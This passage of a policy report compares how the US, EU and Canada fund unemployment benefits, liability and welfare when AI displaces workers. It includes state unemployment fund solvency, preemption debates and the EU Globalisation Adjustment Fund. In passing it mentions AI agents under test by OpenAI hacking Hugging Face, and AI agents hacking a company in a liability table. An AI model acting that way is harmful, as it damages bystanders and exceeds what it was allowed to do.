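Supporters of federal limits also object to one state setting policy for the rest. Vermont's rule requiring labels on genetically modified food had been in effect for less than a month when Congress replaced it with a much weaker national one. Fu and Phillips-Robins think such a step makes sense if a state's rule is unusual, flawed and likely to become the national standard. In 2025 they judged that Colorado's act arguably met the first two conditions but not the third. California's suit is a better example for supporters, because OpenAI is unlikely to build one model for California and another for everyone else. An order from a San Francisco judge could therefore change what customers in Texas receive. California can answer that the risks cross state lines too, and that no federal agency has offered the public the same protection.

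Opponents worry most about deterrence. Suppose a vendor could spend $2 million on tests that would stop its system from wrongly rejecting 100 homeowners' insurance claims worth $30,000 each, preventing $3 million in losses. A vendor that has to compensate every victim will run the tests. If only half the victims can prove their case, the vendor expects testing to save it $1.5 million, which is less than the tests cost, so it skips them. If the law requires no compensation, the vendor has even less reason to test, and the homeowners lose $3 million. CCIA's savings estimate leaves out this kind of loss.

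Supporters can reply that liability is an expensive way to make products safer, and that vendors already risk losing customers and damaging their reputations if their products are unsafe. In the same example, if satisfying 50 sets of rules cost $2 million more than satisfying one, the extra cost would exceed the tests' $1 million net gain. But a single national duty to compensate victims would secure that gain without the extra cost. Compliance costs are therefore a reason to make liability uniform, but they don't justify removing it.

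This is why the lack of a federal substitute matters so much to opponents of preemption. In November 2025, a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general asked Congress to keep a preemption provision out of its annual defence bill (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). They argued that states need to be able to use existing laws and develop new ones. Supporters answer that federal rules can follow, and that the federal government has more expertise on extreme risks such as biological weapons. Fu and Phillips-Robins agree about the expertise but warn that a national regulator may not regulate lightly. Critics accuse both the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of slowing innovation too much. Congress could attach conditions or compensation to preemption.

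Fu and Phillips-Robins suggest letting the federal government regulate the development of AI and leaving most uses to the states. That would work reasonably well for the homeowner, who has a contract with the insurer and can sue it under state law. The insurer can then try to recover its loss from the vendor. Hugging Face, by contrast, was a bystander hacked by agents that OpenAI was still testing. A victim in that position has no business customer to sue, so it bears the loss if federal law protects the developer from state claims.

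## United States: unemployment insurance and welfare in the states

A layoff, unlike a wrongly rejected insurance claim, usually affects a public budget because the worker can draw benefits from a state fund. Suppose one of the insurer's former claims handlers lives in California and earned $70,000 a year.

### From the claim to the employer's tax bill

The handler applies to California's Employment Development Department. She qualifies for unemployment insurance if she lost her job through no fault of her own, earned enough over roughly the past year and is looking for work. California replaces half of a worker's former pay, up to $450 a week, for up to 26 weeks, according to *Fixing Unemployment Insurance* (2024), a report by the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature on the budget. The cap limits her to a third of her old pay and a total of $11,700.

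Employers fund unemployment insurance through federal and state payroll taxes. The federal tax is 6% of the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay, but employers in states that follow federal rules get a credit of 5.4 percentage points, which reduces the tax to 0.6%, or $42 per worker.

Each state decides how much of a worker's pay its unemployment tax covers, as long as it covers at least the first $7,000. The accounting firm EY (2026) lists limits of $7,000 in Tennessee, $9,000 in Texas and $78,200 in Washington. California has kept its limit at $7,000, so its average rate of 3.5% brings in about $250 a year per worker, whether the worker earns $20,000 or $200,000.

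Experience rating ties an employer's tax rate to the benefits paid to its former staff. California compares those benefits with the employer's past contributions and assigns one of 304 possible rates. According to Rauh and Ludwig, no other country sets individual rates like this. They cite research showing that experience rating discourages layoffs but also leads to fewer claims, more appeals by employers and more denials.

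Experience rating recovers little from a company that replaces staff with software, because the company pays the tax only on the staff it keeps. Suppose the insurer has 1,000 employees in California and lays off 400, who each draw $450 a week for 15.2 weeks. Their benefits cost the fund $2.7 million. If the insurer's rate rises from 3.5% to 6.2%, it pays an extra $189 a year for each of its 600 remaining workers, or $113,400. At that pace it would need 24 years to repay the fund. If California taxed the whole $70,000 salary, the same increase would repay the fund in under two and a half years.

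Higher rates also make hiring more expensive. Rauh and Ludwig cite an estimate that higher unemployment taxes reduced hiring enough to account for 12% of unemployment after the 2008 financial crisis. Employers pay no unemployment tax on software subscriptions, so an increase gives them one more reason to automate. An increase of $189 is a weak reason to automate a $70,000 job, but a stronger one for a part-time job that pays $10,000.

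### When a state fund runs out

Federal law doesn't set a minimum reserve for state unemployment insurance funds. Using the federal solvency standard, the U.S. Department of Labor's *State Unemployment Insurance Trust Fund Solvency Report 2026* (2026) divides each state's reserves, as a share of total wages, by the average share of wages it paid out in its three most expensive years of the past two decades. Arkansas began 2026 with reserves of 1.55% of wages and had paid out an average of 1.46% in those three years, so it scores 1.06. Colorado had reserves of 0.55% and average payouts of 1.36%, so it scores 0.40.

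A score of 1 meets the standard and means that the fund could pay benefits for about one year of a severe recession without new tax revenue. On January 1, 2026, 18 states met the standard, down from 31 at the start of 2020. California scored 0.00 and last reached 1 in 1990.

A state that runs out of money borrows from the federal government and keeps paying benefits, so the handler wouldn't notice. Her former employer would pay more tax if the loan lasted about two years. If a state still owes money on two consecutive January 1sts and hasn't repaid it by November 10 of the second year, its employers lose 0.3 percentage points of their federal tax credit. This costs them $21 per worker, and the amount rises by another $21 for each further year the loan is outstanding. Every employer in the state pays the same amount per worker, whether it is the insurer or a bakery that has never laid anyone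 off.

California's unemployment insurance fund owed $21.4 billion at the start of 2026, or $1,461 for every covered worker. Of the 22 states that borrowed during the pandemic, only California hasn't repaid its debt, according to *UI Fund Debt Projected to Reach $22 Billion* (2026) by CalTax, a taxpayers' group. State officials expect the debt to reach $22 billion at the end of 2026 and fall to $21.4 billion a year later.

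California employers paid a federal unemployment tax of up to $126 per worker for 2025 (Bloomberg Tax, *California, Virgin Islands Get 2025 FUTA Credit Reduction*, 2025). The regular surcharge would raise this to $147 for 2026. A possible further penalty would bring the total to $413 unless California gets a waiver (Coniglio, *California and Virgin Islands May Face Credit Reduction for 2026*, 2026).

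The surcharge raised about $2.4 billion from 2023 to 2025. CalTax says that employers have already paid $5.97 billion, but that sum includes forecasts for 2026 and 2027. The state, not employers, pays the interest on the loan from its general budget, and the California Department of Finance's *Amendment to and Addition of Various Budget Bill Items* puts it at $668 million for 2026–27. Interest on benefits paid years ago therefore leaves California with less money for schools and other services.

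The Legislative Analyst's Office traces the problem to decisions made long before the pandemic. Between 2001 and 2005, California raised its maximum weekly benefit from $230 to $450 but kept taxing only the first $7,000 of pay. The state has used its highest tax schedule since 2004. As layoffs fell after 2011, experience rating lowered the average tax rate from 5.4% to 4.0%, so the fund couldn't build a large reserve even during a long expansion. The office recommends taxing the first $46,800 of pay at about 1.9%. That would cost up to $889 per worker instead of about $250, which helps explain why the legislature has not fixed the system.

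### Concentrated office layoffs in one state

A hypothetical state has 1 million insured workers who earn $70,000 on average, or $70 billion in total. In its worst years it paid benefits equal to 1% of wages, so it needs $700 million to meet the federal standard. It has half that, $350 million, which gives it a score of 0.5. In a normal year, its tax revenue covers its benefits.

Suppose insurers, banks and call centres in the state now lay off 40,000 people over twelve months. The U.S. Department of Labor projects an average benefit of $468.80 a week for 15.2 weeks in fiscal year 2026, or $7,126 per person. At those averages, the layoffs cost the fund $285 million and leave it with $65 million. If the laid-off workers compete for the same few vacancies and all use 26 weeks of benefits, the cost is $488 million and the state has to borrow $138 million. If the state made no other repayments,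 the federal surcharge would pay off the loan, excluding interest, in its fourth year.

The speed of the layoffs determines whether the workers get extended benefits. Under the main federal rule, these start when at least 5% of insured workers have been drawing regular benefits over a 13-week period and that share is well above its level in the previous two years. Nationally, the share is about 1.3%. If the 40,000 layoffs are spread evenly over the year and each worker draws benefits for 26 weeks, about 20,000 draw benefits at any one time. This raises the state's share to 3.3%, which is too low for extended benefits. If all the layoffs happen in the same month, the share reaches 5.3%, and the workers can get 13 more weeks of benefits.

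Those extra weeks would help the workers, but if everyone used them, they would cost $244 million, and the state would owe half. The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), a bill introduced in October, would have the federal government pay the full cost of extended benefits.

### Two federal rescues

In the last two recessions, Congress took over the states' half of extended benefits and added much larger programmes of its own. Rauh and Ludwig report that 36 states emptied their unemployment funds between 2007 and 2009 and ran up more than $50 billion in debt to the federal government. From 2008 to 2013, the federal government spent $230.1 billion on emergency benefits, which let some workers draw benefits for up to 99 weeks. It also waived interest on its loans to states in 2009 and 2010.

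The pandemic response was larger. Congress lengthened benefits, covered self-employed and gig workers, and for four months added $600 a week to every payment. Rauh and Ludwig put federal spending on these programmes at more than $675 billion, compared with the $175 billion that the states paid in benefits. The federal government therefore paid about 79% of the total.

Rauh and Ludwig argue that such rescues act as a soft budget constraint and encourage states to keep reserves low. To save more, a state has to raise payroll taxes or cut benefits, and both are unpopular. Higher taxes can also drive employers away. One study that Rauh and Ludwig cite found that, during a downturn, companies with sites in several states were more likely to close those in states with high unemployment taxes.

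The record supports only part of this argument. The number of states with reserves below the federal standard fell from 31 before the 2008 crisis to 22 before the pandemic, whereas it should have risen if the rescue of 2008–2013 had led states to save less. The long expansion made saving easier, so the rescue may still have discouraged some saving, but the decline shows that a large rescue need not lead to lower reserves. Fewer states meet the standard now than in 2020, which could reflect either the second rescue or the huge cost of the pandemic.

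California's reserves were already inadequate before 2008. Congress had extended benefits in earlier recessions, so an expectation of federal help may have contributed, but the state's old tax limit is enough to explain the shortfall.

Most of the federal money paid for benefits that the states had never promised. States still had to repay the loans they took out for regular benefits, and California's employers paid a surcharge from 2011 to 2018 to clear the debt from the financial crisis. The closest thing to a bailout was general pandemic aid, which many states used to reduce or repay their loans.

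Federal rules now let a state borrow without interest for part of a year only if it has met the solvency standard within the past five years and maintained its taxes. In 2025 Massachusetts agreed to repay $2.03 billion of federal emergency money that it had overdrawn. In June 2026 the Labor Department threatened to penalise states that did not deal with fraud in their unemployment programmes, according to ABC News' *US tells states to deal with unemployment fraud* (2026).

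Defenders reply that the rescues stabilise the whole economy. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, explains that unemployment funds normally run a deficit in a recession because benefit payments rise while payroll tax revenue falls. A state that raised taxes or cut benefits then would deepen the slump, including for businesses in other states. *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (Evermore, 2026) credits the pandemic programmes with much of the quick recovery that began in May 2020. Together with regular benefits, those programmes paid $850 billion to 53 million people. Evermore writes for the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers, and doesn't separate the effect of the benefits from that of businesses reopening.

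Rauh and Ludwig point to drawbacks of the federal unemployment programmes. Between April and July 2020, the typical recipient got 145% of their former pay, and 26 states left the programmes before they ended in September 2021, some because they thought the benefits discouraged work. The research they cite on whether the benefits had that effect is mixed, and one study found little change in employment when the $600 payments stopped. A rescue can both stabilise the economy and weaken the incentive to save, so evidence for one effect is not evidence against the other.

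Emergency programmes put heavy pressure on the state offices that run them. Evermore describes computer systems crashing in nearly every state in April 2020 and organised criminals filing false claims by May. That August, President Trump announced a supplement of $400 a week, of which the states were to pay $100. The states had no money for it, so the administration let them count regular benefits as their contribution. The programme ran out of money on September 5, before half the states had started paying the supplement.

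Weekly new unemployment claims rose from 211,000 to 6.6 million at the start of the pandemic, and in 2026 they are back to about 211,000. If AI added 20,000 claims a week for ten years, more than 10 million additional people would file, but no single week would look like an emergency that calls for a rescue.

### After the benefits run out

Many people who drew unemployment benefits in the recessions of 2001 and 2007–2009 had not found work when their payments ended, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth. Their income and spending fell sharply unless they could move to another programme. Cash welfare is mainly for families with children, and the federal government funds it through a fixed grant, so a state gets no extra federal money when more families need help.

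Until 2025, the federal government paid for most of the other support the handler might need. It covered the full cost of food aid and half the cost of administering it. It pays 50% to 83% of Medicaid costs, depending on the state's average income, and 90% for the low-income adults whom most states have covered since 2014 under the Affordable Care Act. If the handler's care costs $7,000 a year, California pays $700. In states that have not expanded Medicaid to this group, an adult without children usually can't get it unless she has a disability.

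The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 shifts some of these costs. Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* argues that its cuts to food aid and Medicaid leave people who lose their jobs with fewer options. As enacted, the law makes these changes:

| Programme | Previous rule | New rule | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food aid, administration | States pay 50% | States pay 75% | October 2026 |
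| Food aid, benefits | States pay nothing | States pay up to 15% | October 2027 |
| Medicaid for expansion adults, work requirement | No national requirement | 80 hours a month of work, training or community service | January 2027, with extensions possible |
| Medicaid for expansion adults, eligibility checks | Every 12 months | Every 6 months | January 2027 |
| State taxes on most health providers, in expansion states | Up to 6% of revenue | Up to 3.5% by fiscal year 2032 | October 2027 |

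A state's share of the cost of food benefits depends on how often it pays the wrong amount. The state pays nothing if its error rate is below 6%, 5% if the rate is between 6% and 8%, 10% if it is between 8% and 10%, and 15% if it is higher. If 10,000 displaced workers each received $3,000 a year in food aid, a state in the 15% bracket would pay $4.5 million a year, while a state with an error rate below 6% would pay nothing. A rush of applications after layoffs could overload state offices and cause more errors, which would later raise the state's share of the cost for all recipients.

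The Medicaid changes will save states some money by covering fewer people. After six months out of work, the handler has used up her unemployment benefits. To get Medicaid, she has to train or volunteer for 80 hours a month unless she is exempt, for example as the parent of a young child. If she doesn't, she loses coverage, and she or the hospital that treats her pays for her care. A state can ask to suspend the requirement in counties where unemployment reaches 8% or one and a half times the national rate, whichever is lower. That may help after concentrated layoffs, but not when AI displaces a few people in every county.

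States also have to run the additional checks, and the lower cap on provider taxes restricts a common way of funding their share of Medicaid. The 2025 law moves food aid costs from the federal government to the states, while much of the Medicaid cost moves to people who lose coverage.

Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for workers displaced by a national policy, paid for retraining and longer income support when imports eliminated jobs. The Labor Department's authority to approve new groups of workers lapsed on July 1, 2022. The programme did not cover jobs lost to automation alone, so it would not have helped the claims handlers. Its tiny share of the extra benefits after the China shock suggests that it also reached few people.

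### What states have done about AI displacement

State legislators from both parties argued in July 2026 that states can respond to job losses faster than Washington, according to Pluribus News' *Lawmakers tout states' agility in responding to AI's effects on labor market* (2026). The measures states have adopted so far mostly collect information. Proposals to pay displaced workers or tax their employers have not become law.

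| Measure | Status | Type |
|---|---|---|
| New York, AI question on layoff notices | In use since 2025 | Information |
| California, tracker based on benefit claims | Announced by June 2026 | Information |
| Connecticut, AI disclosure on layoff notices | In force since October 2026 | Information |
| California, SB 951 | Signed, takes effect in July 2027 | Information |
| New York, yearly company reports on AI and jobs | Passed by the legislature, unsigned in August 2026 | Information |
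| New Jersey, 26 extra weeks of benefits | Proposed | Money |
| New York, 2% surcharge on companies | Proposed | Money |

New York has the longest record of asking employers whether AI contributed to a mass layoff. In the first year, no employer said that it had, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). Yet companies across the country attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Both figures depend on what employers choose to disclose. A company may want to tell investors that it is using AI to cut costs, but see no advantage in telling the state labour department.

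California's SB 951 requires employers to tell workers when AI is responsible for a mass layoff, and requires the state to publish a quarterly summary. These summaries could miss layoffs if employers don't name AI as the cause. California also has a tracker that avoids this problem by using unemployment claims (Workplace Privacy Report, 2026), but it can miss graduates who never got a first job and anyone who doesn't file a claim. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth cites a 2022 federal finding that almost 75% of potentially eligible unemployed people did not apply for benefits.

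Connecticut has ordered a study of how to track AI-related layoffs and how AI affects entry-level jobs, according to MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*. Under New York's reporting bill, the state would ask companies about reduced hours and jobs they decided not to refill, losses that layoff notices and benefit claims miss.

New Jersey's bill would give workers displaced by AI another 26 weeks of unemployment benefits, which would cost up to $12,200 per person at the national average payment. Before paying, the state would have to decide whether AI caused each layoff. Workers would have a strong reason to say it did, but employers would have reasons to deny it because the bill also requires 90 days' notice before AI-related layoffs and sets penalties of up to $3,000 per worker. New York's experience suggests that the state couldn't rely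 on employers to settle the question.

New York could collect its proposed surcharge largely without proving what caused a layoff. *Assembly Bill A5429A* would add a 2% tax on the business income of certain corporations that use AI or data mining, or that displace more than a set number of workers. A covered company with $10 million of taxable income would pay $200,000, even if its AI had displaced no workers. The surcharge would be harder to avoid than a payroll tax, because New York generally taxes corporate income according to where a company's customers are, not where its staff work. The bill was still in an Assembly committee at the end of 2025.

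## European Union: common promotion, national welfare states

When a US state's unemployment fund runs out, the federal government lends it money and the benefits continue. The EU has no such standing arrangement. If the insurer from the earlier example laid off its 100 claims handlers in Portugal, Portugal would pay almost all of their unemployment benefits and later welfare, although the EU sets most of the rules for the software that replaced them.

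### What the treaties allow

The EU has only the powers its treaties give it. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU replace differing national laws with common ones so that businesses can sell across borders. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, rests mainly on that article. Such a law needs the approval of the European Parliament and of the Council, where national ministers vote. In the Council, at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must vote for it.

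The AI Act also generally bars member states from adding their own restrictions on developing, selling or using AI systems. This works like preemption in the United States, except that the EU has replaced the national rules with its own. The act still allows national laws that give workers more protection when employers use AI.

The EU can open the European market to AI by qualified majority under Article 114. That article doesn't extend to taxes or employees' rights, so the EU could not use it to tax automation or guarantee severance pay. Minimum standards for social security come under Article 153, which requires all 27 governments to agree, so any one of them can block a common standard for unemployment benefits.

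The principle of subsidiarity gives member states some protection. National parliaments have eight weeks to object to a proposed law, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, must review it if they cast a third of their votes against it. The Commission must also assess the proposal's financial impact and keep the burden on national governments in proportion to the proposal's aim. But these safeguards apply only to draft laws, and the EU's two main plans for promoting AI are policy papers. National parliaments therefore had no formal chance to object to them, and the Commission did not have to assess their financial impact.

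### A budget of 1% of national income

The EU's annual budget is about 1% of its members' combined national income, or roughly €190 billion in 2026. National governments spend about 19% of GDP on social protection, which came to around €3.3 trillion in 2023. Their spending on unemployment alone is roughly as large as the whole EU budget, most of which goes to farming, poorer regions and other long-term programmes. EU treaties also require a balanced budget, so in normal times the EU can't borrow to support member states in a recession the way the US federal government does.

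EU rules also limit how much member states can borrow. A deficit above 3% of GDP can lead to formal proceedings, and since 2024 each government has had to keep the growth of its spending within an agreed path. The path excludes the part of unemployment spending that rises and falls with the economic cycle. If AI raised unemployment permanently, the extra benefits would count, and the government would have to cut other spending or raise taxes to stay on the path.

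### What the EU does to speed adoption

The AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 is mainly about computing power. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* page lists €10 billion between 2021 and 2027 for "AI factories", centres where companies and researchers can train and adapt models, and a target of at least 13 in operation by 2026. A separate initiative, InvestAI, aims to raise €200 billion, including €20 billion for much larger "gigafactories", according to the Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan Q&A*. Private investors have pledged most of the €200 billion, so the EU itself will spend far less.

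The Apply AI Strategy followed in October 2025 and deals with companies' use of AI. Only 13.5% of EU businesses used AI when the European Commission wrote the strategy. The EU wants 75% of companies to use AI, cloud computing or big data by 2030. The strategy calls on companies and public bodies to adopt an "AI first policy", which means considering AI whenever they try to solve a problem. More than 250 local innovation hubs will advise smaller firms. The strategy also promises access to training for workers at risk of displacement, and closer monitoring of AI's effect on jobs.

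The strategy's €1 billion comes from existing programmes such as Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund. That is less than 0.01% of the EU's annual GDP, so it probably does little to change the overall speed of adoption. Lewis Silkin's *Apply AI* (2025) points out that the strategy brings no new AI legislation, so member states can ignore it without breaking the law.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, by contrast, is binding. This amendment to the AI Act took effect on July 27, 2026, as *The National Law Review* reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It postpones the duties for high-risk systems, which include AI that screens job applicants, rates borrowers or decides who gets public benefits. Those duties were to start in August 2026 and now start on December 2, 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the start date moves from August 2027 to August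 2, 2028.

Supporters of the delay argued that companies couldn't comply because the technical standards they needed weren't ready. The delay makes adoption cheaper in the meantime and postpones employers' duty to tell staff before using a high-risk system at work. The amendment also adds regulation by banning apps that create fake nude images of people.

| Measure | Main content | Effect on member states |
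|---|---|---|
| AI Continent Action Plan, 2025 | Computing centres and private investment | Voluntary; offers money |
| Apply AI Strategy, 2025 | About €1 billion, advice and training | Voluntary; offers money |
| AI Act with Digital Omnibus, 2026 | Common rules, with later dates for high-risk systems | Binding, applies directly |
| Product Liability Directive, 2024 | Compensation for harm from defective products, including software | Binding, through national laws |

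### The Globalisation Adjustment Fund

The EU's closest equivalent to a common fund for people who lose their jobs is the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for Displaced Workers, set up in 2007. It pays for training, career advice, job-search help and business start-ups, but not for ordinary unemployment benefits. By February 2026, it had spent €727 million to help 181,167 people in 20 member states, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement for a broader European Globalisation Adjustment Fund* (2026). Its spending has averaged less than €40 million a year for the whole EU.

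A member state can apply if at least 200 people lose their jobs at one company and its suppliers within four months. Layoffs at several companies in the same region or industry can also qualify. The EU pays 60% to 85% of the cost of the measures, depending on the country, and the member state pays the rest.

Since 2021 the cause of the layoffs has not mattered, so a member state doesn't have to prove that AI displaced anyone. Proving this would be the main difficulty with New Jersey's proposed benefits. In October 2026, for example, the European Parliament approved €1.1 million for 351 Finnish paper workers whose industry had lost customers partly because of digitalisation, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs approve €1.1m rescue package for Finland's struggling paper workers* (2026).

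Few governments use the fund. The European Commission's *Activities of the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for Displaced Workers* (2025) counts seven applications in 2023 and 2024, covering 5,643 workers. Over the same two years, 514 restructurings in the EU each involved at least 200 job losses, according to figures in the European Commission's *Mid-term evaluation of the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for Displaced Workers* (2025).

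This is surprising given the matching-grant rule. A 60% share adds €1.50 to each euro that a member state spends, and an 85% share adds €5.67, which should attract many applications. But the money took an average of 5.5 months to arrive between 2021 and 2024, and 16 member states called the EU's procedure lengthy or complex in a 2024 survey. Some governments prefer other EU funds that are already available to them.

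Belgium made five of the seven applications and requested 77% of the money. The EU rejected none of the seven, so Belgium's large share doesn't show political favouritism. Belgian officials know how to apply, and the Walloon region already has special units for redundant workers. Theory predicts that case-by-case aid will follow political influence more closely than job losses. Here the aid did not follow job losses, but the reason seems to be administrative experience rather than political influence.

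The fund could originally spend up to €186 million a year in 2018 prices, but in 2024 the EU cut this ceiling to €30 million to free up money for Ukraine, natural disasters and other needs. The European Commission's *Mobilisation of the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for Displaced Workers* (2026) gives the ceiling for 2026 as €35.1 million in current prices. The EU had approved only €16.4 million in grants over 2023 and 2024 together, so the cut mostly removed money that nobody had requested. Demand has since grown, and in October 2026 alone Parliament approved about €8 million, including the money for the paper workers and the three grants described in The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament approves €6.91m fund to help redundant workers in three nations* (2026).

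One large bankruptcy can use much of the annual ceiling. According to EU Reporter's *European Globalization Adjustment Fund (EGF)* (2025), the proposed grant for 5,800 workers laid off by Northvolt, a Swedish battery maker, was €8.5 million, or about a quarter of the annual ceiling.

If AI displaced 100,000 office workers across the EU in one year, about 0.05% of everyone in work, the fund's ceiling would cover about 9,350 of them at the average grant requested in 2023 and 2024, €3,759 per worker. Unemployment benefits of €1,200 a month for eight months would cost €960 million for all 100,000. A full package of training and advice, at the recent average of €4,907 per person, would cost another €491 million. The fund could pay at most 2.4% of the €1.45 billion total.

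Many of these workers might not qualify in any case. Allianz Partners' plan to cut up to 1,800 jobs across Europe would meet the threshold in a country where at least 200 people left within four months, but perhaps not in one where it cut 50 jobs. The rules allow exceptions for small labour markets and, in exceptional circumstances, for smaller companies elsewhere. Gradual job losses at many large employers would qualify less easily.

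A change in May 2026, set out in the Council of the EU's *Support to workers affected by imminent job displacement in enterprises undergoing restructuring* (2026), opened the fund to workers whose employers plan to lay them off. The employer must be planning at least 200 layoffs in one member state, with similar exceptions, and must pay the national share of the cost. It can receive up to €4 million per member state per year. At least 40% of the fund's annual money is reserved for people who have already lost their jobs, but employers can use any of that share still unused after June.

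The change moves part of the cost to the company that benefits from the restructuring, which is closer to fiscal equivalence. But the EU still pays at least 60%, so a profitable insurer could get help retraining staff it no longer needs. The rules are meant to limit this by excluding anything the employer already owes under national law or a collective agreement.

The Commission had also wanted Parliament and the Council to approve the fund's budget once a year, which would have shortened the approval process from 21 weeks to 11, but the final law left this out. In December 2026, an €800,000 grant for 200 Finnish woodworkers still needed separate votes in both institutions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU steps in to aid Finland's struggling woodworkers after mass layoffs* (2026).

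It is hard to tell how well the fund works. The European Commission says 81% of the workers the fund helped found a job within 18 months. That figure appears to come from just four cases, and about half of the workers in them had lost tourism jobs in Estonia during the pandemic. Tourism recovered, so many would probably have found work anyway. Of 200 German foundry workers, only 47% had a job after 18 months. In the seven completed cases that the mid-term evaluation examined, about half of the workers were employed when the measures ended.

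The fund expires at the end of 2027. The Commission's proposal for the 2028–2034 budget, published in July 2025, includes no separate successor. Member states would instead plan support for displaced workers within broad national programmes that also cover farming and regional development. Combining the funding could make the money quicker to use, but a government could also spend it on farmers instead.

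### SURE: loans for a sudden crisis

The EU provided far more money for workers during the pandemic. SURE, a temporary scheme created in May 2020, lent €98.4 billion to 19 member states, mainly for short-time work, in which employers cut hours instead of jobs and the government replaces part of the lost wages. The loans supported about 31 million people in 2020. The EU borrowed the money on financial markets, backed by €25 billion in guarantees from the member states.

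Because the member states have to repay the loans, they still bear most of the cost. The Commission estimates that the loans' lower interest rate saved them about €9 billion, or 9% of the amount they borrowed. Countries that could already borrow cheaply, such as Germany, did not take out these loans.

SURE fits the prediction that a central government will help when unemployment jumps everywhere at once. To get a loan, a government had to show that its spending on short-time work or similar measures had risen suddenly and severely because of the pandemic. The EU created SURE under a treaty article that covers exceptional events and requires only a qualified majority. A slow loss of office jobs would be hard to present as an exceptional event.

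Short-time work also suits a temporary slump better than permanent job losses. A hotel needs its staff again when guests return, but an insurer whose software handles claims well may never need its claims handlers back. The 2026 rules for the Globalisation Adjustment Fund exclude short-time work for this reason. Proposals for a permanent European unemployment reinsurance scheme go further than SURE, but the EU has not adopted any of them.

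### Liability for harm

The AI Liability Directive, one of two laws the Commission proposed in 2022 to help people harmed by AI, would have applied to claims under national law in which the victim has to prove fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. Both powers might have helped a job applicant rejected by biased software. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Fault-based claims for harm caused by AI therefore remain subject to 27 sets of national rules on proof.

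The other proposal became the revised Product Liability Directive. A directive sets out what member states' laws must achieve, and each state then writes its own. This one makes manufacturers compensate people for harm from defective products, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Those products now expressly include software and AI. Compensation covers death, injury, psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files.

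*EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) describes how the directive makes defects easier to prove. If a product obviously malfunctions in normal use, a court can presume it was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. Manufacturers may also have to disclose evidence. These rules could determine the outcome for someone injured by an AI system that only its developer can inspect.

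Many harms from AI are outside the directive, however:

| Harm | Covered by the directive? | Main law that applies |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty diagnostic software injures a patient | Yes | National law based on the directive |
| An insurer's system wrongly rejects a storm claim | No, the loss is purely financial | National contract and insurance law |
| Biased software rejects a job applicant | No | National discrimination law, with EU minimum standards |
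| AI agents hack a company | No, only individuals can claim | National negligence law |

The directive also lets member states decide whether manufacturers are liable for defects that nobody could have discovered when the product went on sale. Most countries with a draft law exempt manufacturers in that case, but Finland does not. If a medical AI system failed in a way that no test could have revealed, a Finnish patient could get compensation from the manufacturer. A German patient generally could not under these rules, and German health insurance would probably pay for the treatment. Each country also decides how far to compensate for pain and suffering.

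On other points, member states may not give victims more or less protection than the directive does. Finland and Sweden have drafted rules that would make it easier to presume a defect, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that the courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

All member states must put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026. By August, according to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. The directive applies only to products put on the market after December 8, so older AI systems remain under the 1985 directive it replaces.

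A victim in a country that misses the deadline generally can't rely directly on the directive against a private company. But in Francovich (1991), the Court of Justice held that a member state can owe compensation to people who suffer a loss because it failed to implement a directive. A late government could therefore have to pay for harm that the manufacturer should have covered.

### Do votes in the Council remove the mismatch?

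One could object that the EU has no mismatch, because the governments that pay for displacement also vote on EU law. US states have no such vote in Congress. The Digital Omnibus could not have passed without broad support from national governments, and the Council adopts most laws with no government voting against them.

The tax figures support this objection. Member states collect at least 99% of all taxes in the EU and pay nearly all the welfare costs. A typical government in the Council therefore bears a share of the costs similar to its share of the gains, which gives it a reason to choose a sensible speed of AI adoption. In this respect, the Council may be a better judge of AI adoption than the US Congress.

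But governments differ in what they gain or lose from AI adoption. Suppose 27 member states of equal size vote on a law that speeds it up. Eighteen would gain €1 billion each, and nine with many call centres would lose €3 billion each. The 18 have two-thirds of the votes and the population, so they could pass the law even though the EU as a whole would lose €9 billion. If every government had a veto, the law would fail. The 18 couldn't win the other nine's agreement with compensation, because their €18 billion gain wouldn't cover the nine's €27 billion loss.

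If the law instead cost the nine countries €1 billion each, the EU would gain €9 billion overall, and the winners could compensate the losers and still benefit. A qualified majority could still pass the law without requiring compensation. The losing countries could ask for a common unemployment fund in return, but a single government can block new minimum standards for social security, and the EU's long-term budget also requires unanimity. Governments trade favours across laws, which may protect a country that is often outvoted, but there is no guarantee that it will recover its losses.

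Member states also don't vote on everything the EU does. The Commission didn't need the Council's approval to publish the AI Continent Action Plan or the Apply AI Strategy, although the Council had agreed to the programmes that fund them. Once a law such as the AI Act is in force, member states generally can't amend or repeal it unless the Commission proposes the change.

National governments share some welfare costs with local governments. German municipalities, for example, pay part of the rent of long-term unemployed people, but the federal government casts Germany's vote in the Council.

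## Canada: federal unemployment insurance, provincial liability and social assistance

Any EU government can block a common standard for unemployment benefits. Canada's provinces once had similar leverage over a national scheme, but all of them gave it up in 1940. The federal government has insured workers against unemployment ever since, while the provinces kept responsibility for last-resort social assistance and most liability law.

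### How unemployment insurance became federal

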